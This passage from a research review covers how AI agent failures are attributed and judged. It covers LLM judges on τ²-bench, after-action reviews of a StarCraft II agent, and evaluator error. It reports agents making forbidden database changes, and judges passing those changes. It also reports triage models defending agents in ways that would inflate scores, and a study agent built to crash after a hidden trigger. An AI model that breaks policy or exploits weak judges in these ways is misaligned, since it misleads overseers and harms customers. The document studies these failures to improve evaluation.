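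Agreement on the decisive step is usually lower. TraceElephant's annotators had an alpha of 0.64, and pairs of students labelling *LongRCA Bench* chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. The studies used different runs and annotators, so these figures don't isolate the effect of asking for the decisive step, but there are good reasons to expect lower agreement on that question.

Many disagreements about which step caused a failure disappear when reviewers only have to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. Three experts who each blame a different step of the refund run (2, 4 and 5) still agree that the agent was at fault. Suppose two reviewers sort 200 failed runs into agent faults and task defects. Each attributes 60 runs to task defects, and they disagree about six runs. Their observed agreement is 0.97 and chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so kappa is 0.39 / 0.42,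 or about 0.93. This kappa would be the same even if they named different steps in about half of the 137 runs that both blame on the agent.

The coarse question is also easier to settle with evidence. If the tests import a function that the description never names, a reviewer can point to the line. But to show that step 4 was decisive, the reviewer has to establish what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at that step.

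*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) describes SkillTriage, a program that classifies failures caused by skills, the packaged instructions that agents load for particular jobs. In a test on 125 failures, SkillTriage matched the human label for the broad category in 93.6% of cases and for the exact subcategory in 88.8%. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, "not broken" was not the engineers' most common choice for any flagged task, but their judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in only 74% of cases.

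Reviewers can still disagree when they have only two answers to choose from. When two of Shah and colleagues' annotators first decided which software projects counted as agentic AI, their kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.83 after they refined the criteria. For the refund run, reviewers would need a rule about whether the shop's search tool belongs to the agent or to the task. They would also need a way to record that the agent and the test were both at fault.

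Hu and colleagues also built AutoTriage, in which a language model investigates each failure. They tried three models with three levels of access: reading the text only, browsing the files, and running code in an isolated copy of the environment. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with full access, reached a kappa of 0.833. Running code helped some models more than others.

Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task and produced plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the cause. A developer who discarded every task such a model labelled defective would also discard real failures, which would raise the agent's score without improving the agent. Blaming the agent for a broken task harms training, because the penalty teaches the agent to avoid behaviour that may have been correct.

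### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Deployed services have no answer key, so their owners often have an LLM judge read the record and decide whether the agent succeeded. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested whether such a judge can replace a benchmark's own scoring.

Im ran agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each agent attempted each task three times under four conditions, three of which added safeguards, for 2,160 runs in total. Four evaluators then scored every run:

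- The benchmark's scoring compares the final database and the required actions with the answer key.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and tool calls. Im asked it twice about each run and counted a split verdict as a pass.
- A second version of the judge also reads the company's policy.
- A simple rule, with no language model, checks whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred. If only one of these is true, the run fails.

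In one run, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passes the run, but the benchmark fails it and the rule flags a change that should not have happened.

The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of runs, but it agreed with the benchmark in only 56.2%. The first figure measures reliability (whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated), not validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). A program that passed every run would be perfectly reliable and would agree with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, the share of runs the benchmark passed. The judge barely improved on this. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and Im's counts imply a kappa of about 0.07 between the judge and the benchmark.

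The 98.2% agreement is about 6 points higher than chance would produce. The judge passed about 96% of all runs, so two random sets of verdicts with that pass rate would agree about 92% of the time.

Other automated scores are less repeatable. When Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated the same setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, which uses an LLM judge, the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Averaging many scores would reduce this variation but would not correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

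### What two people found in 120 runs

Benchmarks contain mistakes too, so a judge that disagrees with the benchmark may still be right. Im and a colleague therefore labelled 120 of the runs separately, without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the answer key. They assessed whether the agent in each run handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and made the right decision about whether to change the database.

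The two annotators' kappas were 0.69 for the task, 0.48 for the decision about the database and 0.32 for policy compliance. They met to clarify the policy question and labelled it again, but its kappa barely changed, at 0.31. Raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but both annotators also answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. They discussed the evidence to settle the remaining disagreements, which affected 62 of the 120 runs.

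In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent made a forbidden database change. The original judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im had shortened long records to fit a limit, so the judge might have missed something, but with the full records it still passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it. Im then tried stronger models on the full records. The last column of the table is weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

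| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 | Agreement with people on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 | 82% |

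Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the small judge. When given the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct. Its perfect record on forbidden changes is therefore much less useful, because a judge that failed every run would have the same record.

None of the four original evaluators judged policy compliance better than answering "compliant" every time, which would have matched the human labels in 69% of runs. The human annotators agreed only weakly with each other, so it is hard to say how much of this poor result is due to the evaluators.

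The study has other limits. Im designed it and was one of the two annotators, and the second worked at the same company. All the judges came from OpenAI, and newer models or other prompts could do better. The main result held on the labels where both annotators had agreed from the start, as the original judge still passed every forbidden change.

### What the simple rule already knows

The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes because of how Im defined them. A run counted as one of the 11 if the annotators said the decision about the database was wrong and the agent had made a change the answer key did not call for. The rule reports exactly those changes, so it could not have missed any. The more informative results are that the rule failed only two of the 55 fully correct runs, and that three of the four GPT-4.1-class judges passed at least ten of the forbidden changes.

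The rule also doesn't check the content of a change. People judged the decision about the database to be wrong in 53 of the 120 runs, and the rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but the content or timing was wrong. The $80 refund is a mistake of this kind. The rule would pass that run because the customer was due a refund and the agent paid one.

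The rule depends on knowing whether a customer's request should change the database, and a deployed service doesn't know this. Im suggests that a company could specify it in advance for each type of request. That would work for questions about opening hours, which should never change the database, but not for cancellations, because the policy allows some and forbids others, and it is the agent's job to tell them apart. The company could write more detailed conditions, but that would mean building much of the policy into software, and Cao's audit suggests that this is hardest for complicated policies.

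Im's safeguards show what can go wrong with such software. Before each database change, a language model checked whether the policy allowed it, and the strictest condition blocked changes that repeatedly failed the check. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of runs, and the safeguards did not significantly reduce that rate.

In one retail run, the checking model rejected a legitimate order change five times because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The agent had retrieved the status, but the harness passed only the first 800 characters of each message to the checking model, and the status began at character 950. The run ended without the change, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The model acting as the agent made no mistake, but an evaluation of the whole system should still count this as the agent's failure. The fix is to pass the whole message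 to the checking model.

### Right result, broken rule

Benchmarks that check only the final state wrongly pass agents that break a rule on the way to the right result. Cao and colleagues found faults in 27% to 78% of successful τ-bench runs, counting false statements and ignored wishes as well as forbidden actions. Im cites a narrower count by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found hidden policy violations in 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data in τ²-bench's airline tasks, even though the final state matched the answer key.

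The refund agent could do this by paying $50 without looking up the order, if the policy requires a lookup before every payment. The customer would get the right amount and the database would look correct, but skipping the lookup on the next ticket could send money to someone who never bought anything.

Such violations matter more when an agent must succeed consistently. Cao and colleagues gave each agent four attempts at every task. GPT-5 succeeded all four times on 58% of retail tasks, but it did so without a detected violation on only 24%. No other model did better in either domain.

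*AutoOntologyBench* (2026), which tests agents that build and use structured knowledge, reports two success scores. *S* is 1 if the final result passes and 0 otherwise. The stricter score, *S*<sup>v</sup> = *S* × 1[ν = 0], also requires that ν, the number of forbidden changes that took effect, be 0. If the system blocks a forbidden request, the benchmark logs it but does not count it in ν. This suits an owner who cares about damage, but an engineer looking for faults would also want the blocked requests, because the agent may make the same request in a system that doesn't block it.

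The verdict can also depend on when compliance is checked. After their meeting, Im and the second annotator counted a run as compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had broken a rule earlier and undone the violation. By that standard, a refund agent that paid $80, recovered the money and then paid $50 would have complied.

A simulated customer can also hide an agent's bad decision. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench runs in which the customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent could not carry out the action, and the run passed because the database had not changed. Datasets such as Who&When contain only failed runs, so they leave out faults like this one, where the run passes by accident.

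## An experiment with evaluators who had no AI training

Many people who judge agents, such as a refund manager or a test pilot, know the agent's task well but have never studied AI. In the early 2020s, a group at Oregon State University developed a debriefing procedure for such people and tested in a controlled experiment whether it helped them find an agent's faults. The work predates today's language-model agents, but few other experiments have scored people without AI training against a list of known faults.

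### From army debriefing to AI

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to assess soldiers after training exercises. A leader gathers information about the exercise, restates its objectives and asks open questions until the group agrees on what happened. The group then discusses what went wrong and makes a plan for future training. Hospitals and fire services have since adopted versions of the method. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall, but those studies covered reviews of human performance.

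Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted the review for a person assessing an AI agent. It has seven steps, and the assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 throughout the run:

1. A facilitator explains the situation and how the evaluation will work.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor states what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches and describes what actually happened.
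5. The assessor works out why it happened, with the help of an explanation of the agent's decision.
6. The assessor draws a lesson from the decision, such as what the agent should have done differently.
7. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

Soldiers can tell the group why they acted as they did, whereas evaluators learn the StarCraft II agent's reasons from a diagram of its search tree. The army uses its review to spread knowledge through a team, while the AI version is meant to help one person reach a judgment.

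Someone reviewing the refund agent would have to write down, before seeing the payment, that the agent should confirm which policy is in force and then pay $50. That should make the skipped date check easier to notice, even though nothing in the record shows that it was skipped.

### The studies before the experiment

The researchers had first tested explanations alone. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw which parts of the screen most influenced the agent, some saw the rewards it expected, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. In every group, success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely between situations.

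The team then built the StarCraft II agent, and Mai and colleagues tried the review on 11 students who knew strategy games but had not taken an AI class. Many found that the questions kept their thinking organised, but several read too much into the diagrams. One felt certain that the agent was trying to destroy a particular enemy base, and another described a plan that went back to the beginning of the game. The agent looked only two rounds ahead, so the diagram could not have shown such a plan.

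Dodge and colleagues then gave the review to 22 more students. Half saw the agent's predictions of future states, and half saw only the possible actions and their estimated values. The students who saw the predictions made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, including nine reports of faults or confusing predictions. One of these students pointed out that the agent had predicted the wrong number of marines. The other students made 20 statements that drew on the explanation, including four reports of faults, all of them disagreements about strategy, such as asking why the agent had not spent all its money.

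All 22 students used the review, so this study tested the diagram and not the review. Dodge and colleagues also acknowledge that their two studies provide little evidence about whether participants correctly understood how the agent worked.

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), five experts who had helped develop or design the same agent spent about four hours looking for faults in games it had lost. They soon skipped the early decisions, where almost every action had a similar estimated chance of winning, and concentrated on moments just before that estimate fell sharply. They found, for example, that the agent had predicted a damaged base would regain health. They suggested this happened because the agent won so often late in its training that it had rarely encountered states where its own bases were close to destruction.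 But they had no list of known faults to check against, so nobody knows what share they missed.

### What the experiment compared

Khanna and colleagues then ran the first controlled test of the review. They recruited 65 people who had at least ten hours of experience with real-time strategy games and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They assigned each person to one of two groups by coin flip and held the sessions over video calls because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

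Everyone had a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes and learned that the agent would lose the game. They then watched a replay that paused at the 8th and 15th decision points, and looked for problems in a diagram of the agent's reasoning. They had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision. Both groups saw the same diagram, which showed five of the 20 actions the agent had considered (the two best, the middle one and the two worst), along with the states and chances of winning it predicted for each.

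| | With the review (33 people) | Without the review (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's move | Predict the move | Predict the move |
| After the move | Describe what the agent did, why, and what should change | Describe what the agent did |
| Reading the diagram | Finish one row before starting another | Move around freely |
| For each problem | Mark the place, answer the same three questions and add a label if desired | Mark the place, rate the severity and describe the problem |

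The review therefore combined several changes, and the experiment can't show which of them helped. Both groups predicted the move, so the experiment also can't show whether doing so is useful, although Dodge and colleagues had thought it an especially powerful part of the process.

### Two of the ten faults

To build the answer key, Khanna and colleagues wrote scripts that searched the agent's predictions for objective mistakes, such as violations of the game's rules. They checked the results by hand and chose ten faults, five at each decision point. Half came from the network that predicts the next state, and half from the network that estimates how the game will end.

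In one state prediction, the agent had four buildings producing marines, a type of soldier, in the top lane. Under the rules, it should have had at most four marines there, but it predicted 21.

In one of the faulty estimates, the agent put its chance of winning at more than 99% if it bought one marine building, but at 0.1% if it bought two. The marine building is the cheapest, and buying one more could not lower the agent's chances that much.

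A player can recognise both mistakes without knowing anything about neural networks. This makes them good test material but limits what the experiment can show about people without AI training. If the agent had estimated its chance of winning at 70% when the true figure was 55%, for example, it could easily have made a bad decision. A script that looked for broken rules would not have caught the bad estimate, and a participant could not have proved it wrong.

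### More reports, and better ones

Each fault was worth two points, one for marking the right place in the diagram and one for describing the fault correctly. A partly correct description earned half a point. If someone reported the same fault several times, only the best marks counted. The scores for each person were then:

recall = points / (2 × 10 faults)

precision = points / (2 × number of reports)

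Suppose a participant files 13 reports. They fully identify two faults and locate a third without describing it correctly, which earns five points. Their recall is 5/20, or 0.25, and their precision is 5/26, or about 0.19.

This measure differs slightly from the usual precision, because a second report of the same fault lowers the score even if it is accurate, and one report that covers two faults can earn four points instead of two.

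| Average per person | With the review | Without the review |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |
| Recall, faults in predicting the next state | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Recall, faults in estimating the outcome | 0.208 | 0.075 |

The difference in recall is large and holds for both kinds of fault. The evidence for better precision is weaker. The difference in precision was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it was not significant when Khanna and colleagues analysed the two kinds of fault separately.

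Filing more reports tends to raise recall by itself, but the review group's extra reports seem to have been reasonably good. On average, its members each filed 6.9 more reports than members of the comparison group and earned 3.1 more points. That is about 22% of the points available for those extra reports, while the comparison group's average precision was about 12%.

### "Almost six times as likely"

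Khanna and colleagues describe people who used the review as "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, based on an odds ratio of 5.889. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 5.889 gives a chance of about 40%, which is four times as likely, not six. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two chances only when the event is rare in both groups.

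Average recall differs by a factor of 2.9. Even treating the two recall figures as probabilities gives an odds ratio of only about 3.5. The published figure may be higher because it averages the ratios for individual faults, some of which hardly anyone in the comparison group found. It is safer to say that recall was about three times as high, which is still a big improvement.

### Extra time and extra writing

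The review group also spent significantly more time on both decisions. A procedure that gets people to look longer may still be worth using for that reason alone, but an employer who wants better fault-finding could simply ask people to keep looking, which is cheaper than training facilitators. To find out whether the review adds anything beyond extra time, an experiment would need a comparison group that spends the same time searching without the review.

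The two groups' ratings of how demanding the work felt did not differ significantly. However, 14 of the 65 people did not complete that questionnaire, and the sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

The review may also have made it easier to earn points for description, because its users answered three questions about each problem and so gave the graders more text in which to find a correct one. Someone in the comparison group might have understood a fault equally well but written too little to get full credit. Grading only the answer to "what is wrong here?" in both groups would remove this advantage.

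### Why the scores were so low

Even with the review, people earned fewer than five of the 20 points on average. Several features of the experiment lowered the scores, so the scores alone don't show that people without AI training are bad at finding an agent's faults.

The sessions lasted two hours, including the tutorial, which Khanna and colleagues think was too short. They also chose not to define "problem", telling participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." This encouraged people to report doubts and disagreements about strategy. Such a report could describe a failure by that person's standards, but it would get no credit unless it matched one of the ten faults in the key.

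A key of only ten faults also makes precision hard to interpret, because the agent may well have had others. The average review participant filed about 13 reports and earned 4.7 points. If three of the reports that earned no points had described real faults missing from the key, precision would have been about 0.40 instead of 0.18. Recall has a similar problem, since it measures only the share of the ten known faults that people found.

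Participants attached about 70 labels such as "no problem" to places they had first suspected and then cleared. If these labels were counted as reports of faults, they lowered the review group's precision even when the participant was right.

Other features made the task easier than real work. Pilot participants could rarely find some of the agent's natural mistakes, so Khanna and colleagues exaggerated nine of the ten. They raised the number of marines in the first example by hand and changed a predicted win into a predicted loss in the second. The agent could also produce such reversals on its own. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues show two purchases that differ by one marine but have estimated chances of winning of 98.7% and 0.5%.

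Khanna and colleagues exaggerated every fault except one, a marine missing from one of three predictions that should have matched. Some people in the review group found this fault, but nobody in the comparison group did. The paper numbers another fault inconsistently, so this result probably, though not certainly, belongs to the missing marine. One fault is little evidence, but it suggests that recall would have been lower without the exaggeration.

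The researchers had also chosen the two decisions because they contained faults, and had trimmed the diagram to parts that included those faults. Someone investigating a lost game would first have to choose which of up to 40 decisions to examine. Tabatabai and colleagues later extended the review to help with this choice by having the user look for sudden changes in charts of the whole game before examining any one decision. They illustrate the extended review with an imagined user but do not test it with real users.

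Finally, the experiment included no decisions that experts had checked and found free of faults, so we don't know how often participants would have marked sound reasoning as faulty. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, where faults are rarer.

Most of these conditions applied to both groups, so they barely weaken the comparison. But 0.233 isn't a reliable estimate of what people without AI training can find. The experiment also had no group with AI training, so it can't show how much training would have helped. The five developers who examined the agent worked together, chose which decisions to examine and had no answer key, so their results aren't comparable with those of the two groups.

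### What the labels reveal

Khanna and colleagues sorted the labels that people in the review group gave their reports. Three kinds of label correlated with higher total scores: those that used AI concepts, such as "bad prediction" (a correlation of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none), those about counting or arithmetic (0.50), and those that used game concepts (0.46). Labels that only numbered the problems or recorded their location did not correlate with higher scores.

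We would expect this pattern because the ten faults in the key are impossible troop counts, broken game rules and predictions that contradict each other, and people who find them will naturally describe them in those terms. One participant used the label "Nexus health" (a nexus is a base) after noticing that an enemy base's health bar was low in one predicted state and full in the next. That appears to be one of the ten faults, and the participant probably chose the label because they had already found it.

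Labelling could also help people find faults. Someone who calls a problem "troop_calculation" may decide to count the troops in the rest of the diagram. Khanna and colleagues suggest that labels encourage people to explain the agent's behaviour to themselves, a habit that education researchers associate with better learning. But careful participants might write more informative labels and also find more faults, without either causing the other. People who filed more reports also had more chances to write informative labels and find faults.

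With only 33 people in the group, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the highest one runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so we can't conclude anything from the order of the three kinds of label. To test whether labelling helps, researchers could give everyone the review but let only a randomly chosen half add labels. Telling people to use particular words would be a poor substitute, because a person can write "bad prediction" next to a good one.

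### Later studies

The same group used the review again in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Ten people ranked six altered versions of an agent that played a generalised form of noughts and crosses, and they did well overall. Everyone used the review, so the study can't show whether it helped.

Later controlled studies have mostly compared explanations or displays. *ASQ-IT* (2023) tested a tool that lets people search for videos of an agent in situations they specify. Eight people used it to investigate a faulty agent, while five watched a fixed selection of clips. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a clear advantage for the tool, but the sample was very small, and all 13 people had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning.

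*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) is closer to the Oregon State experiment in its choice of participants. It describes a 70-person randomised trial, aimed at people without AI expertise, of whether an explanation helps them recognise why an agent failed. But its comparison group received no explanation, whereas Khanna and colleagues gave both of their groups the same explanation and varied what people did with it.

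For language-model agents, *From Watching to Steering* (2026) asked 20 people who had used coding agents about ten records of real coding sessions, including where an error was and what had caused it. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with a new visual display and 76% with the agent's ordinary log. These scores are much higher than those in the StarCraft experiment, but the questions were multiple choice. Picking the right fault from a short list is much easier than searching a diagram without knowing what is wrong or how many faults there are.

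None of these later experiments randomly assigned people to work with or without an after-action review, so the 2022 result still rests on one game, one agent and ten faults.

Applying the review to language-model agents would also require a new source of explanations, because these agents have no search tree to inspect. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for people who work with an AI teammate in Minecraft. After a mission, they can replay it from either player's viewpoint and ask GPT-4 questions about what the teammate did. GPT-4 answers from logs of the teammate's observations and actions, along with notes on how the teammate works. This is convenient for people without AI training, but GPT-4 may make mistakes of its own. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's explanations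 of robot logs were clear but not consistently accurate.

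## Telling the evaluator's error from the agent's

In the StarCraft experiment, one participant noticed that the agent predicted it would gain a baneling, a type of soldier, while its enemy saved money. Yet its estimated chance of winning stayed at 98%. "I would think it would increase," the participant wrote in a report quoted by Khanna and colleagues. This may be a real fault, because a network that doesn't account for an extra soldier could misjudge closer games too. But a chance of 98% has little room to rise, and an increase to 98.4% might not show on the screen. The baneling may also have been useless, since banelings beat marines but lose to immortals. The report alone doesn't show whether the agent or the participant was wrong.

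### What else can produce a report, or prevent one

Apart from a real fault, a report can come from the evaluator's limited knowledge, a misleading explanation or a different idea of what is good enough. Each of these can also hide a real fault, as the refund agent illustrates:

| Source of error | Report of a fault that isn't there | Real fault missed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak domain knowledge | The evaluator knows only the old policy and objects to a correct $50 refund | The same evaluator accepts the $80 refund |
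| Misreading a probability | The agent is 90% sure a payment will go through, it fails once, and the evaluator calls the estimate wrong | The evaluator treats 90% as certainty and never asks what happens otherwise |
| Expecting human-like reasoning | The agent looks up the order before reading the ticket closely, which a careful clerk wouldn't do | The agent handles a hard ticket well, so the evaluator doesn't check the easy ones |
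| Misleading explanation | A summary leaves out a date check that the agent made | A summary includes a date check that the agent never made |
| Different standard | The evaluator wants an apology with every refund | The evaluator thinks $30 is a fair price for a happy customer |

Evaluators also miss faults because they run out of time, or because they suspect something but don't think it worth reporting.

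An explanation can mislead by leaving things out, even when everything in it is true. *ASQ-IT* tested 13 people on a faulty driving agent made by joining two agents. One drove normally until a particular event occurred, and then the other took over and tried to hit other cars. Participants knew about the collisions and had to work out which event triggered them. Of the five who watched a fixed set of clips, three considered the right trigger but rejected it for a broader, partly correct answer. Of the eight who could request clips of particular situations, five found the right trigger at some point, and four of them kept it. All the participants had some AI training, so the wrong answers probably came more from the clips than from the participants, although 13 people are too few to be sure.

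The 70-person trial in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* gives stronger evidence that the explanation matters. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simulated world, then chose from 16 possible answers to identify what had changed in its surroundings. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. That group chose the right answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the others and about 6% for random guessing. Many of the misses without the pictures therefore came from missing information rather than an inability to reason about the agent.

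The agent failed in all four scenarios, so the study could not measure how often people report a fault when nothing is wrong. The group with the pictures also reported more trust in the system, although they had never seen the agent succeed. If extra trust makes people check less, an explanation could help them diagnose a known failure but make them slower to notice the next one.

### Thirty flags in a hundred decisions

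Suppose an evaluator reads 100 of the refund agent's decisions and flags 30 as faulty. Perhaps there are 30 faults and the evaluator found them all. Or perhaps there are only 10, and the evaluator caught 9 of them and also flagged 21 of the 90 sound decisions. The number of flags alone doesn't show whether the shop has an unreliable agent or an unreliable evaluator.

Let *f* be the number of faulty decisions, *H* the share of them that the evaluator flags (the hit rate, or recall), and *F* the share of sound decisions that the evaluator flags (the false alarm rate). Then:

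*f* × *H* + (100 − *f*) × *F* = 30

This is one equation with three unknowns, so it has many possible solutions. Using the same evaluator on a second agent adds another equation, but also another unknown, the number of faults that agent made.

Now suppose the shop mixes in 20 decisions that it knows are sound. An evaluator who makes no errors flags none of them. One who flags 21 of every 90 sound decisions should flag about 4.7 of the 20 on average. That evaluator has only a 0.5% chance of flagging none, so the 20 decisions are enough to separate the two cases.

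They are not enough to count the agent's faults. Even if the shop knew that the false alarm rate was exactly 21 in 90, the 30 flags could come from 10 faults with 90% caught or from 25 faults with 50% caught. To tell these cases apart, the shop also needs known faults. If it planted 20, the evaluator would flag about 18 in the first case and 10 in the second.

The estimate is also very sensitive to chance. If the evaluator catches 90% of faults and flags four of the 20 sound decisions, the equation gives about 14 faults. With five flags it gives about 8, and with six it gives none. Reducing the standard error to about two faults would take roughly 800 decisions known to be sound.

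### Sensitivity and willingness to report

Two evaluators can be equally good at detecting faults and still file very different numbers of reports, because one reports a fault at the slightest doubt. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), separates this readiness to report from the ability to detect. It assumes that each decision raises some suspicion in the evaluator, and that faulty decisions raise more on average. The evaluator reports a fault when the suspicion passes a personal threshold.

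Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty and for sound decisions. Willingness to report depends on the threshold, *c*, and a lower threshold means more reports. In the simplest version, where suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of decision:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The evaluator who caught 9 of 10 faults and flagged 21 of 90 sound decisions has a *d′* of about 2.0 and a *c* of about −0.28, which indicates a slight lean towards reporting faults.

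Another evaluator might be equally able to tell faults from sound decisions but use a stricter threshold, raising false alarms on only 5% of sound decisions. This evaluator would catch about 64% of the faults and file about 11 reports instead of 30. Precision would rise from 30% to 59% because of the threshold alone.

Users of the after-action review filed more reports and found more faults. A lower threshold for reporting could explain both, but it would normally reduce precision, and their precision was somewhat higher. This is weak evidence that the review improved sensitivity. Settling the question would require the false alarm rate, which can't be calculated without sections of the diagram known to be sound.

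Khanna and colleagues let participants mark a report as "definitely", "maybe" or "never mind". If some sections were known to be sound, researchers could calculate a hit rate and a false alarm rate for the "definitely" reports alone, then for the "definitely" and "maybe" reports together. Better results at both levels would be much stronger evidence of sensitivity than a single score.

### Judging a decision by its result

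Knowing how a run ended can also change an evaluator's verdict. Baron and Hershey tested this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), five studies in which students judged medical decisions and gambles. The students had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, and also learned the result. They rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well. The result affected their ratings even though the students who were asked said it should not.

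A result can be legitimate evidence about a decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If a refund goes wrong, for example, an evaluator can reasonably look for a warning that the agent ignored. Baron and Hershey ruled out this use of the result by giving evaluators the information the decision-maker had. Evaluators of agents rarely have such complete records, so it is hard to say how much of their reaction to a bad result is bias.

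Khanna and colleagues told everyone in advance that the agent would lose, which may have made both groups readier to report problems. A simple precaution is to hide the ending until the evaluator has judged each step. Researchers could also measure the bias by showing half of the evaluators a version that is identical up to the payment but in which the refund happens to be right.

When results are delayed, people may also respond to a failure by changing the wrong thing. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play six naval battles. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI agent gave advice on defence and another on attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then received a final score.

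The timing of the defence had the larger effect on scores, and sending defenders late and gradually worked best. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often kept their defensive strategy and attacked later in the next game. They made this change much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong decisions, and the wrong AI adviser, for their losses.

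That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the conclusion is inferred from what players changed rather than from what they said had gone wrong. The games also varied in difficulty and in the quality of the advice, so a new tactic may have been a response to the new game. Holding back attackers also keeps aircraft available for defence, a sensible precaution after losing a carrier. Still, a refund manager asked which step to fix right after a customer complaint may make a similar mistake, because the payment is easier to notice than the choice of document.

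### Planted faults, clean controls and a crossed design

The most direct way to measure an evaluator is to test it on decisions already known to be faulty or sound, provided they resemble the decisions it normally grades. An evaluator that catches a prediction of 21 marines where the rules allow four may miss a prediction of five. Sound test cases are often harder to make than faulty ones, because someone has to be sure that nothing is wrong with them. A shop can confirm that a refund was sound by checking the policy and the amount, but when a research agent has several reasonable ways to search the web, judging a search sound would depend on an expert's opinion.

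Evaluators should know that some of the material may be sound, but not how much or which parts. Otherwise they may keep searching until they find something to report, especially if they are told to find problems.

To find out whether AI training matters, researchers could give sound and altered agents to people with and without that training. Suppose each agent makes 100 decisions and the altered one has 25 planted faults. The average numbers of flags, which are invented, might be:

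| Evaluators | Sound agent | Altered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI training | 24 | 38 |
| With AI training | 8 | 30 |

Untrained evaluators flagged 24% of the sound agent's decisions. At that rate, 18 of their 38 flags on the altered agent were false alarms, so they found 20 of its 25 faults. By the same calculation, the trained evaluators raised 6 false alarms and found 24 faults. A researcher who used only the altered agent might conclude that the untrained evaluators were more thorough, because they filed more reports.

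This calculation assumes that evaluators treat sound decisions the same way in both agents. If one obvious fault makes them suspicious of everything else, the calculation will overstate how many faults they found. The comparison also assumes that the groups differ only in AI training, but people who have studied AI may also be better at mathematics or more used to reading logs. Teaching AI to a randomly chosen half of the participants would solve this, though a short course may not match years of experience. A full study would also vary domain knowledge, because a refund manager and a machine-learning engineer could miss different faults.

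Neither the StarCraft experiment nor the study of faulty driving agents compared people with and without AI training.

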